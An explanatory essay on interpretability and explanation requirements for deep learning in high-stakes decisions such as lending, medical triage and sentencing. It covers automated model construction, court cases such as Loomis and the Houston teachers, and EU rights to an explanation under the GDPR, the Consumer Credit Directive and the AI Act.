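# Interpretability requirements for deep learning in high-stakes settings, and whether automated model construction can be made to explain itself

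## What do explanation and automated model construction mean here?

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to past cases to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, doctors use them in diagnosis, and American courts use them to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. These are high-stakes decisions, meaning that an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. People expect reasons for such decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many laws and institutions rest on a right to ask for them, and gives the example of a bank customer who asks why her credit limit is low. Many recent models are deep networks, which produce an answer without a reason. Software also increasingly chooses the network's design, so the engineers who run it may not be able to say why the network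 has that design.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and she asks why. A deep network used 200 facts about her (income, debts, months since her last missed payment and so on) to estimate her chance of default at 11%, above the lender's limit of 8%. A search program chose the network's design. An engineer gave the program a range of possible designs and a file of old loans, and it tried a few hundred designs and kept the one that best predicted which borrowers had defaulted.

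The digital bank Nubank already uses something close to this, with slightly less automation than the invented lender. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which Nubank uses to make credit decisions for over 100 million customers. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes each customer's transactions. It has 330 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A second network processes 291 further items, including credit-bureau scores. An automated search of 60 trials chose the second network's hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. People chose the rest, partly because a single full training run took seven days on eight high-end processors, which made hundreds of runs impractical.

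### What a deep network computes

A deep network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a bend to the sum, often by replacing negative values with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Suppose the lender's network has four hidden layers of 1,000 units each between the 200 facts and the final score. The first layer needs 201,000 parameters, each of the other three needs 1,001,000, and the final unit needs 1,001, for a total of 3,205,001. That is small by current standards. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on credit scoring and other tasks at the digital bank Revolut.

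Training starts from random weights. A program repeatedly runs records of past loans through the network, compares the predictions with the actual outcomes, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nothing in this procedure makes a weight correspond to an idea that a person would recognise.

In an old-fashioned points score, the weight on missed payments is the number of points that each missed payment takes off, whoever the applicant is. In the lender's network, a weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a unit that has already combined all 200 facts into a mixture with no name. Because of the bend, the same unit may be inactive for one applicant and active for another, so a missed payment can change one person's score and not the next person's. The position of a weight has no meaning either, because an engineer could shuffle the 1,000 units of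 a layer, along with their connections, without changing any prediction. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, also attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters and the non-linear way they interact. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once. If the lender sent the applicant all 3,205,001 numbers, she would have a complete and exact account of how the network reached 11%, but no reason that she could use.

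### Secret models and complicated ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a model may be a "black box" because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing the model's parameters would address the secrecy but not make the model comprehensible. Outsiders can still study the parts of a complicated but open model, and they know its form and which variables it uses. With a secret model, they may not even be able to feed it test cases.

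Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. She cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. Secrecy still encourages complexity, because a rival could easily work out a short formula from its outputs, which gives the owner a motive to make it longer. Many models are at least partly opaque in both ways. Ostroukhov and colleagues, for example, report the number and width of the layers in each Revolut network but give only relative improvements in accuracy, because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive. A court can order a company to hand over a secret model, but that would not make a billion weights understandable.

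### Interpretability, explainability and faithfulness

Officials and researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. CSET treats them as synonyms, while NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes them but uses them in the opposite way from most academic writers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no common definition of explainability among financial authorities. American regulators define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Under the OECD's principles, the people affected should get easily understood information that lets them see how the system arrived at the result. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, wants the workings of the model to be understandable in non-technical terms. A lender could therefore write a technical description of its network that satisfies the American definition but not the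 OECD's.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give reasons for an output, whether or not anyone can follow the model. A points score is interpretable and also provides reasons for its outputs. The lender's deep network is not interpretable, but a second program might still supply reasons after training, known as a post-hoc explanation. Interpretability also depends on the person and the field. Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models readable by design, denies that interpretability can have an all-purpose definition. For example, a short list of conditions suits credit data but may be useless for photographs.

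Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, which is what developers, validators and regulators mostly want. A local explanation covers a single output, which is what a refused applicant wants. Even a model made of plain rules can have simple local explanations but no comprehensible global one. Rudin imagines a model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, any of which is enough. Nobody could take in all of them, but an applicant with a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts meets one, and the lender need show her only that one.

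Her reason in that case is true because the model did apply that rule. Post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model computed. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs without being faithful. Suppose the lender's network ignores postcodes, but people in certain postcodes have missed more payments. A simple rule based on postcode might then reproduce nearly all of the network's refusals, and the lender might wrongly tell the applicant that her address counted against her. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. They approximated its scores with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, when it may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

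She goes further and says that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", since one that agreed with the model everywhere would equal the model, and the lender would not need the original. This is right about an explanation meant to stand in for the whole network, but too strong for a narrower claim. The lender can check the claim "With £4,000 less debt you would have got the loan" by running the network again with the debt changed, and it may be exactly true. It is still incomplete, because it explains very little about how the network reached its answer.

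### Software that builds models

Automated model construction is the use of software to choose a model's type, settings, structure or training method. The lender's network, for example, has four layers of 1,000 units because a program picked those numbers. Every form of automated construction needs someone to supply a search space (the set of candidate models the software may consider), an objective that scores each candidate, and a method for deciding what to try next. The software uses these to select a model.

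*Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026), a study of child deaths in Bangladesh, used a small search that illustrates all three parts, the search space, the objective and the method. The search space contained networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 512 units, three activation functions, and two optional ways to stabilize training. The objective was accuracy on 2017 survey data that the candidates had not trained on, measured as the chance that a network ranks a child who died as higher risk than one who survived. The method was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and recombines and alters them. It ran for 15 generations of 25 candidates each. The winning network had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

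On later test data, that winner did no better, within statistical error, than logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum. The search could not have revealed this, because its space contained only neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) notes that building prior knowledge into a search space makes the search easier but also introduces human bias. If the refused applicant asks why the lender uses a deep network at all, the answer may be that an engineer restricted the search to neural networks before it began.

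The established tools for automated model construction are called AutoML, short for automated machine learning, and they differ in how much they automate. Hyperparameter search automates the least, since people choose the kind of model and the program only tunes its settings, as at Nubank. Pipeline search automates more. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) describes AutoML as the automated selection of all the elements of a machine-learning pipeline, including the learning algorithm and the way raw data become inputs. Neural architecture search looks for the network's structure, meaning how many layers it has, what each one does and how they connect. Elsken and colleagues report that one early success used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Later methods need far less computation.

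The newest form uses an AI agent, a language model that writes training code, runs it, checks the score and tries again. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with older methods at improving the training of a small language model in 24 hours of processor time. The older methods tuned 14 settings within ranges that people had fixed, while one kind of agent could rewrite the training code freely. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better, the starting design scored about 0.991, the best of the older methods averaged 0.9768, and the code-writing agent averaged 0.9770 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short, but each method had only three runs and the spread between runs was roughly ten times the gap between the two averages,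 so it is safer to treat the result as a tie.

However, the older method's log is a table with 14 numbers and a score for each trial, while the agent's log is a collection of rewritten programs in which any line might have changed.

Some systems now combine the forms. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, in which a language model designs and tests networks until it stops improving on them. It then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight alternative parts for each, and a conventional architecture search looks for a good combination. On one image task, this second stage cut the error from 45% to 39%. Twenty slots with eight parts each allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and the second stage tests at most 160, so the winner is only the best design tried, and a better one may exist. The language model also wrote the search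 space, so the bias that Elsken and colleagues attributed to people now has another source.

### The decision, the model and the process

A request to "explain it" can therefore mean three things. The applicant wants an explanation of the decision, which means knowing why this network returned 11% given her 200 facts. A regulator may want an explanation of the trained model, including how it treats applicants in general and whether it penalises people it should not. Either of them might ask about the process that produced the model, including which designs the program tried, whose loans it used to score them, and why it selected this one.

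Research has concentrated on the first of these. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reviewed surveys of the field and found that most cover how to explain a model's predictions but neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the result. Automating model construction adds to what is neglected. *Explaining AutoClustering* (2026) notes that AutoML optimises and recommends a choice of algorithm or setting, so this choice needs explaining as well as any prediction. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, call many AutoML tools black boxes that hide how they build a model. They acknowledge that making steps visible can look like wasted effort when automation exists to free people from them, but argue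 that automation should remove the need for people to take part without removing the option.

Answering one of these requests can leave the others unanswered. The lender might keep a complete record of every candidate, data file, score and choice in the search, and still not know why the winning network refused this applicant. Or its program might have picked a ten-line points system, which anyone can check by hand, and then deleted the log. The applicant could then work out exactly why she was refused, but she could not tell from the points system whether the lender had chosen it by testing it only on loans from a boom year.

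## Why does it matter that a high-stakes decision cannot be explained?

An applicant who is refused a loan may want an explanation to find a mistake, challenge the refusal, check whether the lender discriminates, or learn who is to blame. The lender also has reason to want one, to find out whether its network will make mistakes on future applicants. Explaining the network helps more with some of these aims than with others, and sometimes other evidence works just as well.

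### Finding errors

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a dangerous error comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC (the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

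They were worried because another, less accurate program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But the project wanted a model to help decide who needed a hospital bed. A model that had learned this pattern might have sent asthmatics home, without the care that had been keeping them alive.

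An ordinary accuracy test could not have caught the problem. The asthmatics among the test patients had received the same intensive care, so a model that called them low-risk would have scored well. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule. They never saw the rule in the neural networks, but inferred that the networks had learned it too. They knew how to repair this fault in a network, but worried more about faults nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned to send them home.

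Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, of whom about 11% had died. They used a model of this form:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk, and each g is a coloured grid that does the same for a pair of facts. The model adds the values from 46 curves and 10 grids, then converts the total s into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to 23% or more.

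| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients | Can a doctor read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (another combination of many simple models) | 0.849 | No |
| Curves only | 0.854 | Yes |
| Curves and grids | 0.858 | Yes |

The comparison leaves out the neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks had outperformed logistic regression on these patients by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the curves and grids. On this data set, then, using a readable model reduced accuracy little, if at all.

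The new model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could remove it by deleting or redrawing one curve. Two other curves showed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, probably for a similar reason.

Reading a model does not show whether its patterns are real. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an accident of the data. Size is also a problem, since their similar model of hospital readmissions had over 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with only the top six for each of three patients. In *Transparent ML*, the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit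 a medical model before anyone uses it, which few experts could do with 4,000 terms.

### Contesting a decision

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which Rudin uses as an example of a secret model. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the scores, among other reasons, when refusing probation. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process. He could not check them because the developer, Northpointe, treated how it calculated them as a trade secret.

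In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the court that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, but he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

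The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which helped the state's case. But there is little reason to show a judge a score that makes no difference, and the defendant needs to be able to challenge one that does.

The obstacle in Loomis's case was secrecy. He believed that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Anyone with the formula could have settled this. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Complexity was probably a minor obstacle, since Rudin gives evidence that the formula is simple and reports that a short list of rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

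Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated them with a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and the teachers' union sued.

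SAS kept the program secret from the district as well as the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with much more access than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' results. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It let their claim of unfair procedure go forward but dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to identify good teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

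The two courts reached different conclusions partly because the scores carried different weight. Loomis's judge called the score unnecessary, whereas Houston had made low scores an official reason not to renew a contract.

Secrecy was the main obstacle in Houston too, but publishing the program would not have been enough for a teacher to check her score. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' students, so she would also have needed their data. She would not have needed to understand the program, since an expert could have rerun it. A lender using a deep network could meet the same standard by giving the applicant's adviser the network and her 200 facts. The adviser could then confirm the 11% or discover that the lender had recorded her debts wrongly. But the adviser still could not say why the network gave her actual debts so much weight, so the applicant could not argue that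 it should give them less.

### Detecting discrimination

Explaining individual decisions is a poor way to look for discrimination, because a disparity only appears across many people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women who would all repay apply for loans, and the lender refuses 100 of the men and 200 of the women. The lender can see that something is wrong by comparing the refusal rates, without examining the model's weights.

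Outsiders tested COMPAS in this way while its formula was secret. Bradley cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher-risk. The analysts needed the scores, the defendants' race and a record of who reoffended. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

Finding the cause of a disparity is harder than detecting it. The cause matters because a tool that uses race directly needs a different repair from one that uses facts correlated with race, such as education. Access to the model helps investigators find the cause, as the dispute about gender in Loomis's case showed, and it also helps if they can understand how the model works.

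### Assigning responsibility

When a Houston teacher lost her job over a wrong score, the mistake might have come from a clerk who entered the wrong data, an SAS programmer, or the officials who made the score grounds for dismissal. An explanation of the calculation could help show who made it. However, the District Court did not need one to decide who was responsible for the system. It held that the district could not use SAS's trade secrets as an excuse for violating its employees' rights. In the court's view, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy without disclosing the trade secrets.

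Bradley required judges who consider COMPAS to state other reasons that independently support the sentence, which kept responsibility with a person. A lender could likewise make a named manager answer for each refusal, even if nobody understands the network. An investigator deciding whether that manager was careless would mostly need to know who chose the training data, what tests they ran and what warnings they ignored. Even a complete explanation of how the network turned 200 facts into 11% would not include that information.

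### The case for reliability instead

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should not make explanation a general requirement for AI. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors trust these treatments because of evidence that the drugs work.

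London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which researchers had hoped would protect them, but they got cancer and died at higher rates than participants who didn't take it. Doctors' own judgments are also hard to inspect, because the reason a doctor gives for a decision afterwards may not be the reason she made it.

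Insisting on explanation can lead to more deaths if the readable model is less accurate. In the pneumonia project's first data set, if each patient who died were paired with one who survived, logistic regression would rank the survivor as higher risk in about 23 of every 100 pairs, compared with 14 for the neural network. A readable model can also mislead people, who may assume that one thing causes another because the model associates them.

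London therefore draws a different lesson from the asthma case. He thinks the model was right that asthmatics who receive the usual care are less likely to die, and that the mistake was using this prediction to decide who should get the care. He would allow each system only for the task on which researchers have proved it reliable. He wants them to test it on varied populations, compare it with existing practice in trials that follow patients forward in time, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

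He is right about where the mistake lay. But the trial he recommends would have exposed it by sending asthmatics home and counting the deaths, whereas the researchers found the mistake by reading the rule, before putting any patient at risk. Readable models are also not always less accurate, as the second pneumonia data set shows.

### When conditions change

Testing can show that a model is reliable only under the conditions tested. Aspirin works much the same way in every hospital, but the link between asthma and survival depends on how hospitals treat patients with asthma. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it would change the practice that made the model's predictions accurate.

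A change in how staff record data can by itself make a model's predictions unreliable. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues noticed a strangely shaped curve and found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 75, the model would have no training data in that range on which to base its prediction. A doctor could anticipate this problem after seeing the curve, but not from the AUC alone.

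London's answer is to keep checking models after deployment. Readable models need this too, because people will not recognise every bad pattern they see. But checking detects failures only after they have happened, and it can miss some entirely. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its network learned from boom-year loans and now refuses too many people, the loans it does make might show no sign of the problem.

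### A claim to reasons

London's argument is about medicine, where doctors and patients mostly agree on the goal and can later see whether they achieved it. In criminal sentencing, by contrast, no accuracy test could show that a sentence was deserved. Bradley notes that sentencing has several purposes, including retribution, and that a prediction of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves.

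Even an accurate score describes a group. The Wisconsin corrections department says that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool leaves out. A defendant can point out such a circumstance only if he knows what the score leaves out.

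Loomis could not refuse his sentence the way patients can usually refuse a drug that nobody can explain. The District Court in Texas cited an earlier ruling that fair procedure should both prevent mistakes and make a person feel that the government has treated him fairly. A secret score would not give him that feeling even if it were never wrong. A patient has a similar but weaker claim to an explanation, since she can consent to a treatment without knowing how it works but may still want to know whether the recommendation took account of her other illnesses.

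### What American regulators have accepted

In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI devices that it had allowed onto the market, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology has the most, which Mesko connects with deep learning's strength in analysing images. The list goes back to 1995 and does not separate opaque models from readable ones, so it cannot be used to count the opaque ones. But many of the radiology devices use deep networks, so the FDA does accept opaque models for some medical uses.

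It is less clear that these devices meet London's standard of proven reliability, since most have much weaker evidence behind them than aspirin and lithium do. When the list had 1,247 devices, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% had come through 510(k), a streamlined process for devices similar to ones already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a review of devices cleared up to December 2025, found registered trials that followed patients forward in time for only 34 of them. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may have tested the others for accuracy, but by London's own account about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of trials fail there, after years of promising results.

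Acceptance may also depend on whether a person can check the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. When a program marks a possible tumour, a radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree. A loan officer who sees an estimated 11% chance of default cannot check the estimate this way, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will default.

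## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them. The leading ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a phone contract worth €10 a month. American law is narrower, but specific rules require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

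### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment indicated that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit-rating firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to tell her how the assessment worked.

The firm went to court, arguing that trade-secret protection allowed it to tell CK nothing more. She already had her score and a statement that the firm had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not tell from this how the firm had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the firm sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the firm had already done enough,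 so CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the score the firm had shown CK indicated very good credit, while the assessment the phone company had received made her look unable to afford €10 a month. The firm seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract.

The court appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

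- the personal data that the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the firm had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for instance).

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

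With everything on this list, CK could probably have recalculated her score by hand. The list suits a points score much better than a deep network. The lender's network assigns no fixed value to a missed payment, and its formula has over three million parameters. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of the list EU law required.

### A genuine right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When the article allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

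Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concluded that the GDPR contains no such general right. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but does not bind them.

In paragraph 57 of its ruling, the Court of Justice used that recital to interpret Article 15, and held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the rules that CK could not properly use her right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it.

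Under paragraphs 58 to 61 of the ruling, the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it. A lender in the EU therefore could not satisfy the ruling by sending an applicant its network's weights, nor could it refuse to explain its decision because nobody understands them.

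The lender must describe the principles that its network applied, but its engineers may be unable to name any. However, in paragraph 62, the judges thought that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to state how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and the lender can check it by rerunning its network on the different data, even if nobody understands how the network works.

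A letter to the refused applicant might then read: "We estimated an 11% chance that you would default, and our limit is 8%. With £4,000 less debt, your estimate would have been below the limit." This is probably still too little, because it mentions only her debts. Paragraph 61 requires that she can tell which of her data the lender used, so the letter should at least describe the other kinds of information among the 200 facts. The judges also said only that the Vienna court "could" accept such a statement in a case like CK's, not that one counterfactual would always be enough.

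The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. The ruling gives CK access to the profile that the phone company really used, and the company must explain how it produced that profile, so a clear and plausible account of some other calculation is not enough.

It is less clear how she could catch the firm giving a false account. The GDPR also entitles her to see her personal data and check it for mistakes, but the firm can still misdescribe a calculation that uses correct data. The expert's list of other scores would have helped, but it contained information about other people, and the Court of Justice did not order the firm to give it to her.

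### Trade secrets

When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

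Eric Loomis would have benefited from such a procedure, since even the Wisconsin Supreme Court learned little about how COMPAS worked. A European judge could at least demand the formula and check whether the company had described it truthfully, but would need an expert to check one with three million weights.

The applicant may still never see the formula. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes earlier European cases in which people demanded source code or scoring formulas. In practice, the balancing has led to disclosure of general information, such as the categories of data and the main factors, but not the code or exact parameters. The Court of Justice did not overturn this approach, and it quoted official guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm.

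### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit bureaus, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. An applicant who asks for an explanation might not get one from either. The bureau can say that it only supplied a score, and the lender can say that its own staff made the decision and that it does not know how the bureau calculates scores.

The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. As Górski explains, a bureau's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the bureau, which knows how the score works.

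A loan applicant may first have to prove that the lender relied on her score, which usually only the lender knows. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA by people who wanted to know more about their scores. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the right to details depends on whether the score was decisive in a company's decision. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. They also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and said that it must explain how it weighs each type of data.

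However, the claimants have not yet received anything. The court set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back, so SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026). A court in Dresden will rehear the cases (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

The rulings attracted little attention, partly because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue. Hubrig (2026) still warns, in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), that they set a dangerous course for the future. As the title suggests, the test has a real weakness, because someone who wants to check her score before she applies for a mortgage has no refusal to cite.

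Companies that break these rules can face large penalties. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine under Article 22 and Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. The fine covers both the decisions and the lack of information about them, so it does not show how large the fine for a poor explanation alone would be.

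### Two newer European rights

Since the GDPR, the EU has added a right for people who apply for credit and another for people affected by high-risk AI.

| Right | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A decision by automated processing alone, including a score on which the lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
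| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with serious effects that the person considers harmful | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |

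The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws that member states had to pass a year earlier. It will often help a borrower more than the GDPR. If a loan officer at the invented lender looks at the 11% estimate and signs the refusal, the applicant no longer has to show that the officer drew strongly on the estimate, because the decision involved automated processing either way. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that the applicant can also give her point of view, ask for human intervention and have the creditor review both the assessment and the decision.

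The directive does not define the "logic" that the lender must explain. Górski lists possible meanings, from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description. It is also unclear whether the account must be global, local or both. Before the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only general weights under the GDPR, whereas an adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case wanted both accounts. The directive's wording is similar to the GDPR's, so the 2025 ruling should help courts interpret it. That ruling supports a local account as well, because it gives CK a right to an explanation of her own result.

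Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the directive already does. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading a program's assessment, since the manager's involvement may take the decision outside the GDPR. *The right to explanation* (2025) criticises Article 86 as hard to enforce and weak on accountability.

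It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the EU postponed part of the AI Act just before it was due to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment published in July 2026 delayed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. These sections determine which systems are high-risk and what their makers and users must do. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, so it appears to have started on its original date of 2 August 2026.

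Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply yet. The article is therefore probably in force formally but will have no practical effect until December 2027. A job applicant could argue that it already has effect, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list exists. That argument could succeed, but the list alone does not determine which systems are high-risk, because the classification rule exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

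### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Loomis and the Houston teachers relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds the government but not private lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

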